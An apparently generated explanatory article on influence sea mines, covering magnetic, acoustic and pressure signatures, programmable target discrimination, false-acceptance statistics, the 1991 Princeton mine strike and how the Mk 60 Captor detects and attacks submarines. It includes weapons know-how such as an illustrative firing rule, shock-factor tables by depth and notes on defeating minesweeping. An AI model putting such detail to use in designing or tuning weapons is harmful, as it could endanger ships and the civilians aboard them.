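# Sea mines that choose their targets: Captor, rising mines and programmable influence mines

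## How a sea mine detects a ship and fires

A sea mine is a self-contained explosive device that a navy leaves in the water to destroy ships, submarines or other vessels. Even without exploding, mines can close an area to an enemy or push his traffic into another one, because captains stay out of channels they suspect are mined. The U.S. Navy fact file *US Navy Mines* (2025) lists both uses. Navies still lay mines. In March 2026, American intelligence claimed that Iran had begun to mine the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Indian Express' *How Iran's use of naval mines in Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

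Most sea mines explode where they lie. A smaller group use electronics to compare a passing vessel with criteria that people stored beforehand, and some of these then attack with a torpedo or rocket that leaves the mine. Because people leave these mines unattended, sometimes for months, they come up in arguments over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Much in those arguments depends on how the mines work.

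### Types of mine

Planners sort mines by what sets them off and where they sit. The standard American terms come from *Mine Warfare* (1996), a joint manual of the U.S. Navy and Marine Corps. Its list of weapons is thirty years old, but the physics has not changed.

A contact mine fires when a hull touches its case or something attached to the case. In the classic version, the hull crushes a horn and breaks a vial inside it, releasing liquid that completes a battery and fires the charge. An influence mine fires without contact, in response to a change that a nearby vessel makes in the water or the magnetic field around the mine. A controlled mine fires on command from operators in a station, usually on shore, who track the ship until it comes within reach. Some designs let the operators switch the mine to automatic, after which it works as an influence mine.

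A bottom mine is heavy and rests on the seabed. A moored mine has a buoyant case, which a cable and anchor hold at a chosen depth. Drifting mines, which have no anchor, are not discussed below. A moored mine's need to float limits how much explosive it can carry. The Mk 56, an American moored mine of the 1960s, weighed about 2,000 pounds and carried 360 pounds of explosive.

How a mine is positioned in the water and how it fires are independent, which popular accounts often miss. The Indian Express, for example, describes moored mines as contact mines, but the Mk 56 was moored and fired by magnetic influence.

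### The four signatures

No vessel moves through the sea without disturbing it. The pattern of that disturbance, as a mine's sensors register it, is the vessel's signature.

A ship's magnetic signature comes mostly from its steel, which distorts the earth's magnetic field. The earth's field induces some of the steel's magnetism, and the rest is permanent. Holmes (2006) describes both effects in *Exploitation of a ship's magnetic field signatures* and counts four major magnetic sources aboard a ship. The simplest magnetic mines used a balanced needle that swung and closed a circuit when a ship altered the field. Other mechanisms produce an electrical impulse when the field changes at a set rate. Magnetic storms can also set off some mines, and a heavy swell can trigger a sensitive magnetic sensor.

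A ship's acoustic signature is the noise from its propeller, engines, other machinery and the water running along its hull. A hydrophone (an underwater microphone) picks up this noise, and the mine's circuits check its frequency, loudness and duration. The seismic signature is the part of the noise that travels through the seabed and shakes the mine's case, where a geophone detects the shaking.

Water speeds up as it flows under a moving hull, which lowers its pressure, and a sensor on the bottom can detect this drop as the ship passes. Ocean waves can cause similar pressure changes, so navies use pressure sensors mainly in sheltered water and in combination with another sensor. Pressure sensors are useful because the drop is very hard to fake. Minesweepers tow gear that generates magnetic fields and noise to set mines off harmlessly, but according to the U.S. Navy manual, only a towed vessel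 can reproduce the pressure drop.

Some mines also sense the weak electric current that flows through seawater between a steel hull and a propeller of another metal. Many modern mines combine sensors and fire only if every sensor detects its own type of signal within a set time.

### One engagement, from laying to detonation

The Quickstrike Mk 63, which the U.S. Navy still lists as in service, is a simple example. It is a 1,000-pound aircraft bomb converted into a bottom mine with a kit. The kit adds an arming device and a small booster charge to the nose, and a battery and a target detection device to the tail. The target detection device contains the sensors and logic that determine whether the mine fires. The version covered in the 1996 manual senses magnetic and seismic signatures.

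Before the aircraft takes off, people set how strong a ship's signature must be to trigger the mine, whether a magnetic signal is enough or a seismic one must accompany it, how long the mine stays inert after laying, and when its life ends. The aircraft then drops the mine into shallow water much as it would drop a bomb. The mine sinks to the bottom and may become buried in mud, which has little effect on a magnetic sensor but can weaken acoustic and pressure signals.

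Next, during the arming delay, a clock keeps the mine's circuits open for the chosen time, commonly anything from several minutes to a year. Until the delay ends, neither a ship nor a minesweeper can set the mine off. Where currents run over a hard seabed, a mine can roll and register a false target, so planners may also use the delay to give it up to three days to settle.

Once the mine is armed, its sensors run unattended. As a freighter approaches, the magnetic field at the mine changes and the vibration in the seabed rises. The target detection device checks the strength and duration of each signal. Many influence mines require more than one "look" at the target. After the first look, the circuit may go dormant for a set interval. A second signal must then arrive within a limited period, or the logic does not count the vessel.

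When the freighter has met every condition, it has actuated the mine. Actuation does not always cause an explosion, because some mines have a ship counter, a setting that makes them ignore a chosen number of actuations. Such a mine may subtract one from the count and reset. This mine has no counter, so the firing circuit closes and the booster sets off 453 pounds of explosive.

*The Response of Surface Ships to Underwater Explosions* (Reid, 1996), a report for the Australian defence department, attributes about 53 per cent of the explosion's energy to a shock wave and 47 per cent to a bubble of hot gas. The wave moves faster than sound at first and soon settles to roughly 1,525 metres per second. (The Navy manual gives 500 feet per second, surely a misprint for 5,000.) It lasts less than a thousandth of a second at any point, and it breaks welds and wrecks machinery throughout the ship. The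 bubble acts more slowly. It expands until its pressure falls below that of the sea, collapses, and expands again, pushing water out and drawing it back each time. If it pulses at the hull's natural bending frequency, about two cycles a second, the ship whips along its length and the keel may fail. A charge that explodes a short distance from the hull can therefore do more structural harm than one that touches the hull and blows a hole in it.

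If no suitable vessel comes before a timer runs out, some mines sterilise, meaning they permanently lose the ability to fire, and others blow themselves up.

No person takes part in detection or firing after the mine is dropped. A U.S. Navy manual describes the firing mechanism as testing for a valid target, "an enemy vessel of a given size". The mechanism can estimate size, within limits, but it cannot identify an enemy, because a ship's magnetic field and the vibration it causes in the seabed do not reveal its nationality. The same manual warns that mines can threaten friendly ships as well as hostile ones.

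### Actuation distance and damage distance

Whether a mine damages a ship depends on two distances. The first is the maximum distance at which the ship can actuate the mine, which depends on the ship's signature and on the mine's sensors and sensitivity setting. The second is the damage distance, which the Navy defines as the sideways range from the ship within which the mine must explode to cause a specified level of damage. It depends on the charge, the water and the strength of the hull. Planners distinguish sinking a ship from forcing it to abandon its mission, and both from damage the crew can repair at sea.

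Nothing forces the two distances to agree. Since the chance of actuation falls off with distance and has no sharp edge, planners work with widths. Let $P(y)$ be the probability that a ship passing at sideways distance $y$ actuates the mine, and let $Y_d$ be the damage distance. The actuation width and the damage width are then

$$W_a=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}P(y)\,dy \qquad\text{and}\qquad W_d=\int_{-Y_d}^{Y_d}P(y)\,dy .$$

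A mine's actuation width is the width of the path in which ships set it off, and its damage width is the width of the path in which its charge can disable them. In a hypothetical example, every ship that passes within 150 feet on either side sets off the mine, no ship farther away does, and the charge disables ships out to 100 feet. The actuation width is 300 feet and the damage width is 200 feet. If ships pass at random across the 300 feet, one actuation in three wastes the mine. A planner can prevent this waste by lowering the sensitivity until the mine responds only out to 80 feet, but ships that pass between 80 and 100 feet away will then escape, although the charge could have disabled them.

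Holmes sets out a strategy for choosing the threshold. The choice also depends on the minefield's purpose. A field meant to close a channel should do damage at every actuation, while explosions that hurt nobody can be enough if the aim is only to delay an enemy.

### Why a fixed charge fails in deep water

Depth makes the mismatch far worse. The peak pressure of the shock wave, in megapascals, is roughly

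$$P_0=52.4\left(\frac{W^{1/3}}{R}\right)^{1.18}$$

for $W$ kilograms of TNT at a distance of $R$ metres, in the formula that Reid gives. Doubling the distance cuts the pressure by more than half, while doubling the charge raises it by less than a third.

Navies condense the threat to a hull into a single number, the shock factor. Reid withholds the exact exponent on the charge weight because it is classified, but Vibrationdata's *Surface Ship Shock, SRS, DDAM, MIL-DTL-901, UNDEX* gives the simplest form in use:

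$$SF=\frac{\sqrt{W}}{R},$$

with $W$ now in pounds of TNT and $R$ in feet. The table applies both formulas, and Reid's equation for the gas bubble, to 1,000 pounds of TNT on the seabed directly below a surface ship. It ignores the ship's draught and the reflection of the shock wave off the bottom, which can strengthen the blow in shallow water.

| Depth of water | Peak pressure at the surface | Shock factor | Greatest radius of gas bubble |
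|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ft (18 m) | 19 MPa | 0.53 | 28 ft |
| 100 ft (30 m) | 10 MPa | 0.32 | 25 ft |
| 200 ft (61 m) | 4.6 MPa | 0.16 | 21 ft |
| 600 ft (183 m) | 1.2 MPa | 0.05 | 15 ft |
| 1,000 ft (305 m) | 0.7 MPa | 0.03 | 13 ft |

*Shock factor*, an encyclopaedia entry and so only a rough guide, lists lighting failures for values between 0.1 and 0.15 and negligible damage below 0.1. By this scale, the charge is weak at 200 feet and nearly useless at 600. This fits U.S. Navy advice that bottom mines work best against surface ships at depths of less than 200 feet.

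A bigger charge is not a practical solution, because the shock factor rises only with the square root of the charge's weight. Matching the shock factor of 1,000 pounds at 100 feet would take 100,000 pounds at 1,000 feet. The explosion's gas bubble doesn't help either, because the pressure of deep water compresses it. By Reid's formula, a bubble formed at a depth of 1,000 feet rises less than three feet before it first collapses, compared with about 21 feet for one formed at 100 feet.

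Mooring a mine lifts its charge off the bottom, which works against a ship that passes directly overhead. Submarines are harder to hit because they can pass at any depth as well as on any track. In a passage ten nautical miles wide and 1,000 feet deep, a moored mine with a damage distance of 100 feet would cover about one part in 1,900 of the cross-section. That distance is generous for the 360-pound charge in a Mk 56. Closing the passage would take thousands of mines, each with its own long cable, and currents would drag many of them below their planned depth.

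A ship's magnetic field and the drop in water pressure beneath it fade quickly with distance, but low-frequency sound carries for miles in the deep sea. An acoustic mine in deep water could therefore detect a submarine too far away for its explosive to damage.

Designers have responded in two ways. One is to choose the target better, so that a mine with a single charge uses it on the right kind of vessel when that vessel is within the damage distance. In 1996 the Navy already anticipated computer chips in target detection devices that would let planners be far more selective.

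The other response is to move the warhead toward the target. A rising mine leaves its mooring and travels up to the target by buoyancy or rocket. By the U.S. Navy manual's definition, it has no homing device, only circuits that calculate where the target will be. An encapsulated torpedo mine, such as the American Mk 60 Captor, releases a torpedo that homes on the submarine. The U.S. Navy is developing a successor that works the same way, Hammerhead, for intermediate and deep water.

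Choosing a target is also harder when the warhead travels, because a torpedo can reach every vessel within its range. A bottom mine in a harbour channel can damage only vessels that pass almost directly over it, and the people who laid it had some idea of which vessels those would be.

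## How a programmable mine tells one ship from another

Navies and manufacturers say that mines discriminate, classify, identify or select their targets, often using the four verbs interchangeably. The verbs cover at least five different abilities, and a mine can have the simplest without any of the others. A claim about one ability is easily mistaken for a claim about another.

### Five levels of discrimination

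| Level | Question | Can a signature answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Is a vessel there? | Yes, if it stands out from the background |
| Classification | What type of vessel is it? | Often, with errors |
| Individual identification | Which particular ship is it? | Sometimes, given a good earlier recording |
| Allegiance | Does it belong to an enemy? | No |
| Lawfulness | Does the law of war permit an attack on it? | No |

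Even detecting a ship takes some care. Its magnetic disturbance is very small compared with the earth's field, according to Selvåg's *NATO JRP Electronic MCM NO Phase 1 Report* (2006), a Norwegian survey of sensors that future mines might use. Swell or a magnetic storm would soon set off a mine that fired at every magnetic change.

A programmable mine can classify ships because size, speed and propulsion all affect their signatures. The signatures of a submerged submarine and a laden tanker differ enough that a mine can tell them apart much of the time, and the American Captor mine rejects surface ships.

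Identifying an individual ship is harder. Navies record the noise of particular submarines and warships, and a trained sonar operator can sometimes tell one vessel from others of its class by the sound of a worn bearing or a damaged propeller blade. A mine would have to do this alone, while the ship passed once, using a recording that the ship's next refit could make obsolete. None of the manufacturers discussed below claims that its mines can do it.

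Better sensors would not enable a mine to tell which side a ship is on. Russia built the Kilo class of diesel-electric submarine for its own fleet and also sold it to China, India, Iran and others, so even a mine with perfect classification would recognise a Kilo without being able to tell whose it was. A merchant ship can also change its flag by paperwork, with no change to its engines or steel.

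A mine able to identify individual ships could look up each one's nationality in a stored list. If only the enemy operated a certain class, recognizing the class would be enough. In both cases, people supply the nationality when they write the list or choose the class. The mine measures only how closely a ship resembles one it was programmed to recognize, and the list may go out of date while the mine lies on the seabed. Friendly ships could also transmit a coded sound that stops the mine from firing. This would protect the ships that carried the code, but it would not distinguish a neutral freighter without it from an enemy ship.

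Whether a ship is a lawful target depends on facts even less connected to its hull. The American hospital ships Mercy and Comfort were built as oil tankers and still have a tanker's size and steel hull. A warship whose crew has surrendered may sound the same as it did an hour earlier. An enemy freighter may be a lawful target when it carries ammunition but not when it carries only grain for civilians, and a hydrophone cannot detect the difference.

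### From needles to microprocessors

Older influence mines had their firing criteria built into the hardware. The needle or coil fixed the threshold, and each further condition, such as a second "look", needed its own component. These mines could also do little more than set a minimum signal strength, so one sensitive enough for a patrol boat would also fire at a tanker.

A microprocessor replaces most of this with a program. The sensors turn their signals into numbers, and the software calculates how strong each signal is, how fast it rises, how long it lasts and which signals arrive together. A program can test for a maximum as easily as a minimum, so a mine can ignore ships that are too large or too small. Engineers can change the criteria without rebuilding the mine.

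Better sensors help too. According to Selvåg's survey, a coil measures only the rate at which a magnetic field changes and performs badly when the change takes longer than about a second. A ship's magnetic signal normally lasts between 1 and 30 seconds. A fluxgate magnetometer, an electronic sensor, measures both steady and changing fields, and three of them at right angles also give the field's direction. But a three-axis fluxgate can draw up to a watt, or almost nine kilowatt-hours over a year, while a coil needs a hundredth of a watt or less. That gives designers a reason to keep one low-power sensor running and switch on the others when it detects something.

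Real firing logic is secret, but an invented rule for a medium-sized warship shows the general form:

1. The hydrophone registers machinery noise above a threshold for ten seconds, and the mine switches on its other sensors.
2. The magnetic field changes by at least 100 nanotesla and at most 800 (the earth's field is roughly 50,000).
3. The change lasts between 8 and 25 seconds.
4. The water pressure drops while the magnetic change is under way.
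5. The magnetic signal passes its peak, a sign that the ship is at its closest, and the mine fires.

If any step fails, the program returns to the start. It rejects a magnetic storm because the storm makes no machinery noise, and a small fishing boat because the boat has too little steel.

Each measurement still has more than one possible cause. A vessel 60 metres long at 6 knots and one 150 metres long at 15 knots both take about 19 seconds to pass. At distances well beyond a ship's length, the ship's magnetic field falls off roughly with the cube of the distance, so a ship with eight times the magnetism gives the same reading from twice as far away. A large freighter passing to one side can therefore resemble a small warship overhead. For this reason, the American programme pairs classification with localization, the Navy's term for working out where the vessel is relative to the mine.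 Combining sensors also reduces the ambiguity, because pressure and noise fade with distance at different rates.

### Where the stored criteria come from

A navy can record its own ships' signatures by sailing them over a measuring range. For an enemy's ships it relies on intelligence gathering, and mines can do some of that. In a Spanish Ministry of Defence publication, the Spanish company SAES advertised an exercise version of its Minea mine that measures and records the signatures of passing ships. SAES says the "real intelligence" of the combat version lies in algorithms that relate the different signals to one another.

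People often call the resulting collection a signature library. Some mines may search stored recordings for a match, but American mines, at least as the budget papers describe them, carry rules derived from the library, which stays ashore. The U.S. Navy's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2008), a request to Congress for research money, sets out the steps. Analysts collect data on the vessels of most concern and turn them into digital models. Engineers run the models in simulations and use them to develop firing algorithms and settings.

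The Quickstrike mines originally used two target detection devices, the Mk 57, which combined magnetic and seismic sensing, and the Mk 58, which added pressure. The U.S. Navy's *Mine Warfare Programs*, a guide from about 1999, dates the Pentagon's production decision on their programmable successor, the Mk 71, to 1995 and the start of purchases to 2001. Military Periscope's *Quickstrike bottom mines* puts the Mk 71 in production in the mid-1980s, which looks like an error.

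The Mk 71 has a separate algorithm for each kind of target. The 2008 request lists algorithms for diesel-electric and miniature submarines, fast patrol boats, large ships, hovercraft, high-speed and twin-hulled vessels, and minesweepers and minehunters. Separate algorithms make physical sense because a hovercraft, for example, rides on a cushion of air with almost no hull in the water to lower the pressure beneath it, so rules written for a frigate would probably miss it. The list includes only classes of vessel, with no named ships or nationalities.

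Reprogramming a mine can mean choosing among existing algorithms and settings before laying it, which a crew can do with only a portable device, or writing rules for a new type of target, which has taken the U.S. Navy years. Engineers finished the first version of the hovercraft algorithm in 2007 and planned to test it in the water in 2008. According to the U.S. Navy's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2013), they did not start producing the operational data that minefield planners need for it until 2012, and they expected to still be doing so in 2014. They were also changing the algorithms in response to tests. Money was one constraint, since the project was the Navy's only research programme for mines and its 2008 budget was about $2 million.

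The Navy had not planned on this pace. Around 2001 it had a finished detection device but no money to buy it. In December 2013, 18 years after the production decision, it awarded a $17.2 million contract to develop and build an improved model, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Sechan to improve target-detection and fire-control for Navy's underwater mines* (2013). In its 2020 budget, the U.S. Navy still presented the Mk 71 as the way to make Quickstrike effective against modern targets.

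### What changes a signature

A stored rule assumes that a ship will give tomorrow roughly the signature it gave when someone measured it. Several things upset the assumption.

A faster ship makes more noise, lowers the pressure beneath it further and passes the mine sooner. American naval advice is to keep below 5 or 10 knots in waters that may be mined. A ship drifting with the current produces an even weaker pressure signal.

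A loaded ship sits lower in the water, so its keel passes closer to a mine on the bottom and its hull pushes more water aside. A tanker leaving port with oil may therefore meet a targeting rule that it did not meet on its way in.

Degaussing reduces a ship's magnetic signature. Electric current runs through coils around the ship in three orientations and produces a field that opposes the ship's own. The earth induces part of a ship's magnetism, and that part changes with the ship's heading and position on the globe, so modern warships adjust the current automatically. Degaussing does not hide a ship's magnetism completely, and it works well only if the navy measures its ships regularly. By 2001 the U.S. Navy had let some of its measuring ranges fall into disrepair.

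Strong currents also create turbulence around the hydrophone that partly masks a ship's sound, and marine animals add noise. Rheinmetall, a German arms company whose Italian subsidiary makes sea mines, says its *MURENA* mine has algorithms that compensate for background noise, wave motion and the position in which the mine has settled.

To set off a selective mine, a minesweeper's towed gear has to imitate a ship the mine is programmed to attack. This makes the mine harder to sweep, which is probably as strong a reason for buying it as concern for bystanders. Sweepers can respond by programming their gear with the signature of a specific type of vessel. They can also try jamming the mine with artificial signals that keep its target criteria from being met.

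These changes do not affect all ships equally. Warships, unlike most merchant ships, have degaussing coils and quietened machinery, and their crews know how to use them. When a frigate reduces its signature, it comes to resemble a smaller civilian vessel. A planner who still wants the mine to attack the frigate must loosen the targeting rule, which also makes the mine attack more ships that the planner wanted to spare.

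### One hundred passing ships

The harm done by a loose rule depends heavily on the traffic. In an invented example, 100 ships pass a mine, and 5 of them are warships of the type the planners want to sink. Of these targets, 90 per cent satisfy the mine's firing criteria, but so do 5 per cent of the other ships.

On average, the mine accepts 4.5 of the 5 targets and 4.75 of the 95 other ships. Slightly more than half of the ships it accepts are therefore not targets, even though it classifies at least 90% of both groups correctly.

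In general, if a fraction $p$ of the traffic consists of targets, and the mine accepts a fraction $s$ of targets and a fraction $f$ of everything else, then the share of its actuations that targets cause is

$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}.$$

The next table keeps $s$ at 90 per cent and varies the other two quantities.

| Targets among 100 ships | 5% of others accepted | 1% of others accepted | 0.1% of others accepted |
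|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 49% | 83% | 98% |
| 1 | 15% | 48% | 90% |

The same mine, with the same software, is right 95 per cent of the time in one channel and 15 per cent in another. A manufacturer therefore cannot state how often its mine will hit the right ship without specifying where the mine will lie and which ships will pass it.

A mine fires only once. In the original example, a mine without a ship counter fires on average at about the eleventh ship to pass, and the chance that this ship is a target is a little under one half.

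The planners can tighten the rule. Suppose that tighter limits cut wrong acceptances to 1 per cent but also mean that the mine accepts only 60 per cent of targets. About three-quarters of actuations would then come from targets, but two of the five warships would get through, compared with one in ten under the looser rule. People make this military and moral choice when they set the mine's criteria.

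A mine can reject more non-target ships by requiring two sensors to agree. If each sensor accepted 95 per cent of targets and 22 per cent of other ships, the pair would accept about 90 per cent of targets and 5 per cent of other ships, provided the sensors made their mistakes independently. In practice, a big steel freighter's size contributes to its magnetic field, its noise and the drop in pressure beneath it, so a ship that one sensor wrongly accepts is more likely than average to be accepted by another.

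The mine can also make the same error repeatedly. The 5 per cent in the example might be 5 different ships out of every 100, or one ferry that passes every morning and has a signature within the limits. The mine would accept that ferry every time it sailed under similar conditions.

### What makers claim and what tests have measured

Stonefish, developed by the British company Marconi in the 1980s, became one of the best-known microprocessor-based mines. It lies on the seabed, and its software combines acoustic, magnetic and pressure signals. Most of what outsiders know about how well it distinguishes between ships originally came from the people selling it.

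Italy's Manta is a smaller, simpler mine for shallow water, a squat cone about a metre across. Its logic analyses acoustic and magnetic signals. Rheinmetall's *Sea mines & Depth charges* calls that logic "very reliable" and the mine "combat proved", without naming the combat, and says more than twenty navies use it.

The most ambitious claims are Rheinmetall's for its newest mine, Asteria. According to the company's brochure *ASTERIA*, the mine processes seven influences, including the electric field in the water and the presence of light, and offers "exceptional target selectivity". The brochure lists the mine's diameter and working temperatures, but not how often it accepts the right targets or wrongly accepts other ships. It also does not mention telling friendly ships from enemy ones. An optional acoustic link allows remote control, which could let people ashore use information that the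 sensors cannot provide.

Sweden's Rockan is a more modest design. Its designers focused largely on a low wedge shape that is hard for minehunters to find. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Weapons*, an American catalogue of computer models, lists only acoustic and magnetic firing for it and does not describe it as selective.

The American papers are more useful than the brochures because they mention tests, though they give no scores. In 2007 the Navy tested the submarine, patrol-boat and large-ship algorithms in the water against "representative targets". It ran a second test in 2012 and planned another for 2013 to establish the baseline reliability of the largest Quickstrike with the new device.

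Even good scores against representative targets would measure only how often the mine accepts ships that it should attack. Measuring how often it accepts the wrong ones takes a much longer trial, in which vessels that it should ignore pass over it repeatedly. By a standard statistical rule, a mine would have to ignore about 300 such passes without error before its testers could be 95 per cent confident that its error rate was below 1 per cent. For 5 per cent, about 60 passes would be enough. The ships would need to vary as much as the traffic in the mined channel does, since 300 passes by the same tug would prove little. Some navy may have run such a trial in secret, since it would have good reason to keep the results from an enemy.

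### USS Princeton, 1991

On 18 February 1991, during the war to expel Iraq from Kuwait, two American warships struck mines in the northern Persian Gulf within three hours of each other, according to the U.S. Navy account of the war. The first explosion damaged the helicopter carrier Tripoli. The second cracked the hull of the cruiser Princeton, damaged a rudder and injured three of the crew.

The U.S. Navy log for that day attributes Princeton's damage to a suspected moored mine. A day later, after survey teams from a salvage ship had gone aboard, the Navy concluded from the damage that an influence mine had exploded without touching the hull. Most later accounts identify two Mantas on the seabed, one that exploded under the stern and another that exploded off the starboard bow, probably because of the first blast. *USS Princeton Commemorates Mine Strike Through Damage Control Readiness*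 (Kellums, 2021), a Navy news story, still described them as floating mines. The Manta is a bottom mine and does not float, so the Navy's 1991 conclusion fits it better.

The Manta did impressive damage to Princeton, a cruiser of nearly 10,000 tons that left the area under tow. According to Military Periscope's *Manta bottom-influence mine*, the mine is mainly meant to stop landing craft and small or medium-sized vessels, with large ships as occasional targets.

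The explosion is very weak evidence that the mine discriminated between ships, because a mine that fired at any vessel would have exploded too. Iraq's settings do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the mine had rules that favoured a large warship or would have fired at any vessel that was large enough. Nobody knows how many vessels had already passed over it without setting it off.

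Tripoli is usually said to have hit a moored contact mine, which cannot classify ships, yet the mine damaged an enemy warship, as Iraq intended. Few ships outside the American-led coalition had reason to be in that water during the war, so $p$ in the formula above was close to 1. When nearly every passing ship is a target, a crude mine and a selective one perform about equally well. Where Iraq laid its mines therefore mattered more than whether they could tell ships apart.

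## How the Mk 60 Captor finds and attacks a submarine

The Mk 60 Captor, short for "encapsulated torpedo", had a harder job than Iraq's mines of 1991. The U.S. Navy meant it to wait in deep water for Soviet submarines, in passages that merchant ships also used and American submarines might use. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, dates the Captor's first deployment to 1979, and Seapower's *Navy Is Pushing Advances in Offensive Mine Warfare* dates its withdrawal to 2001.

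Captor's firing logic does not appear to be public. Short descriptions in reference works give the order of events, and physics limits what the mine could have done at each step. This account follows an invented engagement in which a submarine 100 metres down approaches a Captor at 20 knots.

### Laying and mooring

Each mine consisted mainly of a container, an anchor and a Mk 46 Mod 4 torpedo. According to Military Periscope, the container also held a threat analyser and a library of acoustic signatures. Aircraft, surface ships and submarines could lay the mine. NavWeaps lists the aircraft and ship version as 145 inches long including its parachute, 21 inches in diameter and 2,370 pounds in weight. The submarine version had the same diameter, which fits a standard torpedo tube, and was 132 inches long and weighed 2,056 pounds. The torpedo made up roughly a quarter of the weight.

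As the container sank, it let out its anchor on a cable, and the anchor dropped to the sea floor. The container stopped at a preset depth and floated upright at the top of the cable. This was the mine's first automatic step, and a simple one, because water pressure indicates depth. An arming delay, also preset, then had to run out before the mine could attack.

Sources disagree about how deep Captor could go. Some give a maximum of 1,000 feet and others 3,000, while *U.S. Naval Mines and Mining*, a chapter of a 2001 National Research Council report, gives a range of 150 to 600 feet. The last figure looks doubtful because the chapter gives the same range for a mine the Navy had proposed as Captor's replacement, and elsewhere describes Captor as a deep-water mine. It also refers once to the "Mk 56 CAPTOR", although the Mk 56 is a different weapon.

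The other two figures may measure different things, with the capsule 1,000 feet down on a cable anchored in 3,000 feet of water. The torpedo's official depth limit of "greater than 1,200 ft" also fits a capsule at about 1,000 feet better than one at 3,000. This is a guess, but the invented mine is based on it and hangs 300 metres down.

### Listening along the reliable acoustic path

Captor detected vessels with passive sonar, which only receives sound and so does not reveal the mine's position. According to NavWeaps, the mine used the reliable acoustic path, a route sound can take from a shallow source to a deep receiver.

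Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres a second, faster in warmer water and under higher pressure. It bends toward water where it travels more slowly. In much of the ocean the water cools quickly below the surface layer, so sound from a shallow submarine bends downward. A hydrophone near the surface can miss a submarine a few kilometres away because most of the sound has passed underneath.

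Farther down, the temperature hardly changes and the growing pressure speeds sound up again. At the critical depth, sound travels as fast as it does in the fastest water near the surface. A hydrophone at or below that depth receives sound from shallow vessels along a slightly curved path that touches neither the surface nor the bottom. The path is reliable because waves and mud do not scatter the sound, and afternoon warming at the surface changes the path little. The deep water is also quieter, since most noise from distant ships bends back upward before it gets there.

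How deep a mine must hang to use this path depends on temperature. In cold water, each extra degree Celsius adds about 4 metres a second to the speed of sound, and each metre of depth adds about 0.016. If the surface is $\Delta T$ degrees warmer than deep water of uniform temperature, the critical depth in metres is roughly

$$z_c\approx\frac{4\,\Delta T}{0.016}=250\,\Delta T .$$

With a surface ten degrees warmer, the critical depth is about 2,500 metres, far deeper than any published depth for Captor. A capsule at 3,000 feet would reach the critical depth only where the surface was less than four degrees warmer, and one at 1,000 feet only where it was little more than one degree warmer. Far northern seas can have differences this small in winter. Captor could therefore have used the sound path in the cold waters through which Soviet submarines reached the Atlantic. In a warm sea it would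 have had to rely on whatever direct sound reached it.

The bending hardly matters over short distances. Where the water cools by one degree with every 40 metres of depth, sound ends up about 30 metres off a straight line after one kilometre, but about 1.5 kilometres off after seven kilometres. The designers' interest in the path suggests they expected to detect some submarines several kilometres away, well before the mine would release its torpedo.

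### Rejecting surface ships

In the example, a freighter comes within range before the submarine does. The mine's electronics must determine from the sound alone whether it comes from a submarine. According to the VP-4 Association, a group for former members of a Navy patrol squadron, Captor had enough computing power to tell surface ships from submarines by their acoustic signatures, and attacked only submerged targets.

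A ship's propeller, turning close to the surface, creates bubbles that collapse with a loud hiss across a wide range of frequencies. When a submarine is deep, the higher pressure suppresses much of this noise, so the steady tones of its machinery stand out more. A program can compare these features with stored signatures.

A second clue is the direction of the sound. The submarine is 1,000 metres away horizontally and 200 metres above the capsule, so its sound arrives from about 11 degrees above the horizontal. Sound from the freighter, 1,500 metres away at the surface, arrives at the same angle. The angle alone cannot separate them, but it can if the mine also has the distance. For a capsule at depth $D$ and a source at straight-line distance $R$ and upward angle $\theta$, the depth of the source is

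$$d=D-R\sin\theta .$$

This gives 100 metres for the submarine and zero for the freighter. Only sound that arrives from below the horizontal proves by itself that its source is submerged.

Passive sonar at a single point can find a submarine's direction much more easily than its distance. Some accounts of Captor therefore include a stage of active ranging, in which the mine emits a pulse of sound and times the echo. An echo from 1,000 metres away returns after about 1.3 seconds. The VP-4 Association's description includes only passive sonar between detection and release, and the surviving public evidence does not show which is right. A ping would have used battery power and might have alerted the submarine, but by then the torpedo would have been seconds from launch.

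Without a ping, the mine could have estimated distance from loudness. Loudness has the same weakness as magnetic field strength, since a noisy submarine far away can sound like a quiet one nearby. A threshold set for the noisy submarine would miss the quiet one unless it came much closer.

### The decision to release

The mine keeps waiting after the freighter fails the test. Once the submarine passes, the electronics only have to determine whether it is close enough to attack, and no person is involved in that decision.

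Sources commonly give Captor's detection range as about 1,000 metres, but specification lists also give an "effective firing range" of 8,000 yards (7,300 metres). The longer figure matches the official range of the Mk 46 torpedo, as listed by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). It is almost certainly the distance the torpedo can run, copied into the entry for the mine. According to a National Academies discussion of mine warfare, the lethal range of mines grew over 45 years from "a few tens of feet" to half a mile (about 800 metres). Torpedo-carrying mines are the most likely reason for such a jump, which gives some support to the shorter figure.

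A short release distance also suits the torpedo. FAS lists its acquisition range, the distance at which its own sonar can detect a target, as 1,600 yards (1,460 metres), so a submarine 1,000 metres away is already within range. At a reported speed of 45 knots, the torpedo would cover those 1,000 metres in 43 seconds, during which a submarine travelling at 20 knots would move about 450 metres.

A torpedo launched from 7,300 metres away would take more than five minutes to reach the submarine, which by then could be over three kilometres from where the mine detected it. The mine would have to predict the submarine's course, or the torpedo would probably miss.

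The long run is useful for a chase. If a submarine flees directly away at speed $v_s$, a torpedo with speed $v_t$ and total run $L$ can catch it only if the initial distance is no more than

$$L\left(1-\frac{v_s}{v_t}\right).$$

A 45-knot torpedo with a run of 7,300 metres must start within about 2,400 metres of a submarine fleeing at 30 knots to catch it. If it starts 1,000 metres behind, it catches up after running three kilometres. The National Research Council says the Navy designed Captor specifically for the fast, deep-diving submarines of the 1970s, against which this limit on starting distance would have mattered.

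### Search and homing

Once the mine releases it, the Mk 46 swims out of the capsule under its own power. It is a lightweight torpedo, 12.75 inches across, which the Navy introduced in 1965 for ships and aircraft, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 46*. FAS lists both official and reported figures for its performance.

| | Official | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 8,000 yd (7,300 m) | 11,400 to 12,000 yd (10,400 to 11,000 m) |
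| Speed | More than 28 knots | 45 knots |
| Depth | More than 1,200 ft (365 m) | 1,500 ft (460 m) |

The reported speed, range and running time are consistent. At 45 knots, the torpedo covers 12,000 yards in just under eight minutes, and FAS gives a running time of six to eight minutes. The official speed of 28 knots is a minimum, since a fast submarine could outrun a torpedo limited to that speed.

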